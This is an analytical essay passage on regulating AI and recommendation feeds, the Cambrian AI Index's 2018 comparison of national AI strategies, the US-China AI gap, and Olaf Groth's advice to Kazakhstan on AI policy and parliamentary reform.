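Unlike a pill, which contains the same molecule years after approval, a feed's algorithm may be retrained on new clicks every day. Medical regulators faced this problem early. According to Science & Enterprise, the legal scholar Nicholson Price argued that American law authorised a medical device once, even though learning algorithms keep changing. He also considered conventional clinical trials largely inadequate for such algorithms. The FDA has since begun letting device makers get plans for future changes approved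 in advance.

An agency for feeds could copy that by letting the video app retrain daily as long as the goal and the limits on content stayed the same, and requiring a new trial if the company changed either. It would also need the right to inspect the running system. Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can alter its algorithm mid-study without telling outside researchers. A regulator with legal access could at least discover the change.

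### Harms that appear only at scale

A trial with 35,000 people can't show what happens when all 100 million users switch to a new ranking. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiment. They expect the effects of a full switch to be good, because creators would adapt to an audience that rewards constructive posts. With a worse ranking, creators would adapt in the opposite direction, and a small trial would understate the harm.

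Releasing the feed one region at a time helps, because local creators and voters then experience the change together, though it is still an experiment on the public. National politicians and celebrities will not change their behavior for one region, so the agency would depend heavily on monitoring after release. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA model*, the FDA keeps a database of adverse events, and its own analysis of company data sometimes contradicts the company's conclusions. But people whose opinions have shifted over six months may not notice, so they may not report it as a patient would report a symptom. Withdrawing the feed may not help much if people keep following the accounts it led them to.

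Trials are better suited to algorithms that make decisions about individuals. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued for them in *We should test AI the way the FDA tests medicines* (Harvard Business Review, 2021). She worries that predictive algorithms treat correlation as causation and so produce self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if a bank turns down everyone its software predicts won't repay a loan, nobody learns whether the software was right. In a trial, the bank could find out by lending to some of them at random, and most of the result would appear in the borrowers' accounts, not in the behaviour of a whole society.

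Testing AI this way is not simple even in medicine, where trials are routine. In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021), Konstantin Genin and Thomas Grote welcomed calls for more and better trials because few existed and earlier studies might have overstated the benefits. They also warned that such trials raise new methodological problems that researchers had barely discussed.

### The powers regulators have in 2026

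Europe has given regulators some of the authority that Groth and his co-authors wanted, but mostly to act after a model is released. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents, a duty similar to the FDA's adverse-event reporting. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cautions that the duty's scope is legally uncertain.

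Those powers apply to models such as those behind chatbots. For feeds, the more relevant law is the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce risks to civic debate and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Pisani and colleagues suggest using models like theirs to compare possible fixes under that law, although researchers have struggled to get the data. Platforms can change a feed without the prior regulatory approval that is central to the 2019 scheme.

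In the United States, a power to hold back a feed would face a free-speech objection. City & State's *A novel idea to fix algorithms* (2019) raised it as soon as the proposal appeared. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show as protected expression. It did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behavior are also protected, and those feeds are close to the ones Russell describes.

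American proposals now focus on the most powerful AI models instead. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license these models and test, for example, whether a model can copy itself. In ABC News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), Amodei called for government intervention. In September 2026 Groth discussed AI regulation with the San Francisco station KPIX. Cambrian Futures lists the interview under the question of whether people trust AI when the leaders of AI companies raise safety concerns.

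Amodei made his plan more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The plan goes further than an FDA-style trial in one respect, because the government could step in before there was a product to test. But the wait is much shorter than the six months Stray and colleagues took to measure a slight change in political feeling, and the plan is not designed to catch such slow effects.

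David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The AI Now Institute sees the same risk in an FDA for AI, and also that certification could become box-ticking. An agency that needs rare technical skills will hire people who used to work for AI companies or hope to. Psychologists and sociologists depend less on those companies for their careers, which is another reason to give them seats.

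## US-China competition and the choices of other countries

Groth's forecast of clubs led by four powers depends partly on how strong each power is in AI, which his team first tried to measure in 2018. *Comparison of National Strategies to Promote Artificial Intelligence* (Groth, Nitzberg and colleagues, English edition 2019) compared the plans of the United States, China, Britain, France, Finland and South Korea. It was the first half of a 12-country study for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, which wanted to inform the AI strategy the German government was then writing.

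### Scoring countries against the United States

The study scores countries with the Cambrian AI Index, which estimates a country's strength in AI from 26 proxies in three segments. The general requirements segment includes data, computing power and skilled people; research and development includes spending, researchers and publications; and commercialisation includes patents, startups and industrial robots.

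The United States scores 1 on every proxy, and other countries' scores are relative to that. Groth and colleagues average the proxies within each component, then the components within each segment, and finally the three segments. They use no weights because they knew of no research to justify any.

Computing power is one component, measured by five proxies, two of which count supercomputers. In 2018 China had 208 of the world's 500 most powerful machines and the United States had 124, a ratio of 1.68. But China had only 2 of the top 10 and the United States had 6, a ratio of 0.33. The two ratios average about 1.0, which makes the countries look equal. If scores are capped at 1, the first ratio drops to 1 and the average to 0.67. The paper describes a scale from 0 to 1 but does not state a cap, and its chart's axis runs to 1.2.

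A cap would matter more for data. China had about 730 million internet users and the United States 246 million, a ratio of 2.97. Internet users are one of two proxies for data, data is one of four components of the general requirements, and the general requirements are one of three segments of the final score. Capping this ratio at 1 would therefore lower China's final score by 1.97 / (2 × 4 × 3), or about 0.08.

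The proxies also count unequally, even though the study doesn't assign them weights. Patents enforceable abroad are the only proxy in their component, so they determine a twelfth of a country's score, while each computing proxy determines a sixtieth. China did badly on patents, but the study is unclear about how badly. It gives 74 percent as both the American share of the world's internationally enforceable AI patents and the share of American AI patents with equivalents abroad, which are different measures.

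One number enters the index three times. The team counted the scholars doing AI research in each country, then multiplied that count by 7 to estimate master's graduates and by 4 to estimate doctoral students, using all three figures as proxies. The index scores each country relative to the United States, so the multipliers cancel out, and a country with a quarter as many scholars scores 0.25 on all three.

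Another computing proxy in the index is revenue from FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after buying them. The index includes it because Intel and Microsoft were confident that FPGAs would become the dominant AI hardware. Graphics processors, above all Nvidia's, became dominant instead. The index includes Nvidia only as one of a dozen American chip companies.

### The two leaders in 2018

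The United States was ahead on most measures. It had about 1,400 AI startups to China's 383, and 77 of the 100 most influential ones to China's eight. Groth and colleagues counted about 126 American institutes with active AI researchers, more than in the other five countries combined, and 11 in China. (They note that the McKinsey Global Institute put the Chinese figure at 30.)

China was using investment to catch up with the United States. Its startups attracted 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI startups in 2017, against 38 percent for American ones. The index doesn't reflect this because it uses each country's share of deals made in 2016 as a proxy for investment. China was also the only country in the study with measurable economic targets for AI, including an industry worth €130 billion by 2030. The city of Tianjin alone announced a fund of about €12.8 billion.

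Groth and his co-authors considered basic research China's weak point. In 2017 China published more AI papers than any other country, but they were less influential than American or British ones. Groth and his co-authors traced this to reforms that began in the 1980s, when the government cut public funding for universities and encouraged them to work with companies. Researchers then had less reason to spend years on basic questions. China also lacked advanced chips, which became obvious in 2015 when the US government banned some chip sales to it.

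Europe lacked computing power. Many governments were promoting data and training, but of the six countries only China and South Korea also focused on expanding domestic computing capacity. The study concluded that European countries could not compete with the United States or East Asia in this field, and that access to powerful chips had become a strategic necessity. It also argued that more digital economic power would make it easier for Europe to spread its ethical standards.

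### The gap in late 2026

The United States still leads China, but only by months. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December.

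The study was right that China was catching up, but counting startups was a poor way to predict who would matter, since neither Moonshot nor Anthropic existed in 2018. The study also predicted that Chinese companies would have trouble selling AI abroad, partly because they had developed it under Chinese data-protection standards. Open weights remove much of that obstacle, because a German company can run a Chinese model on its own servers without sending any data to China.

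Sources disagree about how China narrowed the gap. One explanation is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

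A company that relies mainly on distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can follow closely but will struggle to take the lead. If Chinese companies would have made most of their progress without distillation, cutting off their access to American models will only slow them down. Even with new data, the Cambrian AI Index could not help settle how much Chinese companies depend on distillation, because it scores each country on its own resources and has no proxy for what one country learns from another's products.

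### From "Cold War 2.0" to a third pole

By March 2019, Groth and Nitzberg were calling US-China competition "Cold War 2.0". That October, according to a summary by Cambrian Futures, Groth and Straube argued in the German newspaper Die Zeit that the conflict was forcing other countries to choose a side and that Europe lacked a competitive model of its own. In another article that autumn, they and Toni Kaatz-Dubberke, a co-author of the 2018 study, warned that the rules would be written in Silicon Valley or Shenzhen unless Germany became more ambitious.

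In August 2025, Groth argued in the business newspaper Handelsblatt that Germany could keep its strategic options open only by using AI on a larger scale, building a working European data market and gaining "compute sovereignty", or control over the computing capacity it depends on. His team had described much the same shortage of computing capacity seven years earlier.

American technology companies are now paying for some of Europe's data centres. Groth discussed these investments on the BBC a month after the Handelsblatt article. The investments give Europe more computing power but not much more control over it. A German-owned data centre using Nvidia chips would also be only partly sovereign, because it would protect Germany if an American cloud company withdrew its service but not if Washington restricted the supply of chips.

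By 2026 Groth described a contest with more than two sides. In February India hosted an international AI summit. Patel, Whitford and colleagues (2026) suggested in an MLex article, *AI's new Cold War*, that the summit might be remembered as the moment the divide began to narrow. Groth based his "third pole" remark on India's data. According to Cambrian Futures' *Olaf was quoted in MLex on AI's emerging "Cold War"*, he said India could use its data to gain a place in computing and become the platform that spreads AI through the global South, "potentially surpassing Europe".

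Data is weak evidence for this. India already had more internet users than the United States in 2016, according to the 2018 study, but that did not make it a leading AI power. The Independent's *Can India become the third pole in global AI dominance?* (2026) reported after the summit that experts found it hard to say how close India had come. Groth's claim is easier to accept if a "pole" means a market that the leaders have to win over. But Europe has been a pole in that sense for years, and it still lacks the competitive model he wanted for it in 2019.

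### Is it a cold war?

Some writers have doubted the Cold War comparison from the start. Georgetown University's *From Cooperation to Competition* (2019) argued that it was becoming less relevant as the rivalry moved to technology, because the world's two largest economies depended on each other and were racing to build faster networks instead of warheads. The two economies certainly depend on each other more than the American and Soviet ones did. But this has limited conflict over technology less than the argument implies, because trade also allows each country to cut off supplies that the other needs.

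In a brief for the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm, Abhivardhan (2026) describes how governments have used chokepoints in the chip supply chain as weapons. He sees separate contests over chips and AI ecosystems rather than a single "tech cold war". This view is more useful than Groth's early framing because a country can depend on the United States for chips and still use Chinese models or join Chinese institutions.

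Calling the competition a race can also weaken testing, because companies in either country have a reason to cut it short if they believe that any delay will let the other country win. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would use up part of a lead that is only months long, but a government could reasonably decide that better testing was worth it. The wait would use up less of the lead if Washington is right that Chinese companies rely on distillation, because they can't copy an American model that doesn't exist yet. Such trade-offs are hard to discuss if people assume that whoever finishes first wins everything.

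Groth's own framing is less extreme. He has consistently been interested in what countries outside the contest can do, and since 2025 he has had a chance to advise one of them.

### Kazakhstan joins both sides

Groth is a member of Kazakhstan's council on AI development, which President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev chairs. Tokayev told the council that AI tends to concentrate capital and technology among global leaders, according to Akorda, the president's office. He fears that the division will become permanent unless governments act soon. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government wants AI to make the economy more efficient and to become an export industry.

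Kazakhstan has avoided the choice that Groth and Straube described in 2019. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an October 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, explains how. In June 2026 Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative on AI and supply chains. Three weeks later it became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. This shows that a country can join both, but not that many will, since none of the other 24 Pax Silica signatories had joined the Chinese organisation by October.

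Kazakhstan's AI plans depend heavily on American technology. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips. RUSI reports that a planned $10 billion data centre project at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, would use 100,000 more graphics processors, some of them from Nvidia. The two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published. China supplies other parts of the system, but the United States could badly damage these plans by withholding chips.

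Groth thinks Kazakhstan can do more than balance between larger powers. In The Astana Times's *AI Could Make Kazakhstan Regional Orchestrator, Says AI Strategist Olaf Groth* (2026), he calls AI "statecraft" and says decisions about it need to come early. He wants the government to show it is serious by buying AI services and using them in public administration. He also proposes a Central Asian data accord, under which countries would trade data with safeguards for privacy and national security. Kazakhstan would supply the AI that drives the market.

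A common technical standard would help, and the 2018 study describes a Finnish project to build one, modelled on the IBAN system for bank transfers. The harder problem is what the neighbours would gain. Tokayev told a conference in Shanghai in July that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. Uzbekistan could raise the same objection to an accord in which it provided data and Kazakhstan provided the AI. It might still join if it could run the models itself or received a share of the revenue, but the accord Groth outlines in the interview includes neither.

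### A faster parliament

In August 2026, Groth also argued that a single-chamber parliament would make Kazakhstan more competitive in technology by speeding up decisions, according to Cambrian Futures. The firm lists the piece under 29 August, after Kazakhstan had already made the change. Voters approved a new constitution in March and elected the new chamber, the Kurultai, on 23 August.

His reason is that a bill can become law sooner if it has to pass only one chamber, and that speed could matter when the technology changes every few months. In The Astana Times's *Observers See Unicameral Parliament as Boost for Stability and Investment* (2026), Domenico Palmieri, head of the Italian Institute of Asia, also expected a single chamber to work more efficiently. He added that only the new parliament's performance would show whether the decision was right.

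The objection is that a second chamber can scrutinise laws and stop hasty ones. Verfassungsblog's *New Old Kazakhstan* (2026), a legal analysis from the week of the referendum, argues that this is particularly valuable where one party tends to dominate or the president is already strong. Both are true of Kazakhstan. The draft constitution also gave the president's bills priority in parliament, set a two-month deadline for passing them, and let the president dismiss the head of the Supreme Court and the human rights ombudsman.

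Later events have strengthened the objection. Crellin and Shelton (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan parliamentary vote cements president's power* that seven state-approved parties took part in the August election while opposition parties were banned, and that the ruling party won comfortably. The Kurultai then elected Tokayev's nominee as speaker, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Kurultai Has Begun Work, but the Intrigue Remains* (2026).

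When Tokayev first proposed abolishing the upper house, many people suspected that he was preparing to become speaker of a stronger parliament, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. He has not done that, but he may not need to. The constitution limits presidents to one seven-year term, but the Constitutional Court has ruled that the incumbent may run again, according to the *Interim Report* (2026) from ODIHR, which observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

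Groth could reply that the old Senate was never much of a check on the president, which is probably true, since he appointed some of its members and his allies dominated the rest. But then it can't have slowed him down much either. Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026, while parliament still had two chambers, and the country had an AI ministry ten days after Tokayev's annual address on the subject. In one of the clearest cases of delay, the first national supercomputer was late because, as RUSI notes, Kazakhstan was waiting for an American export licence, which a faster parliament would not have sped up.
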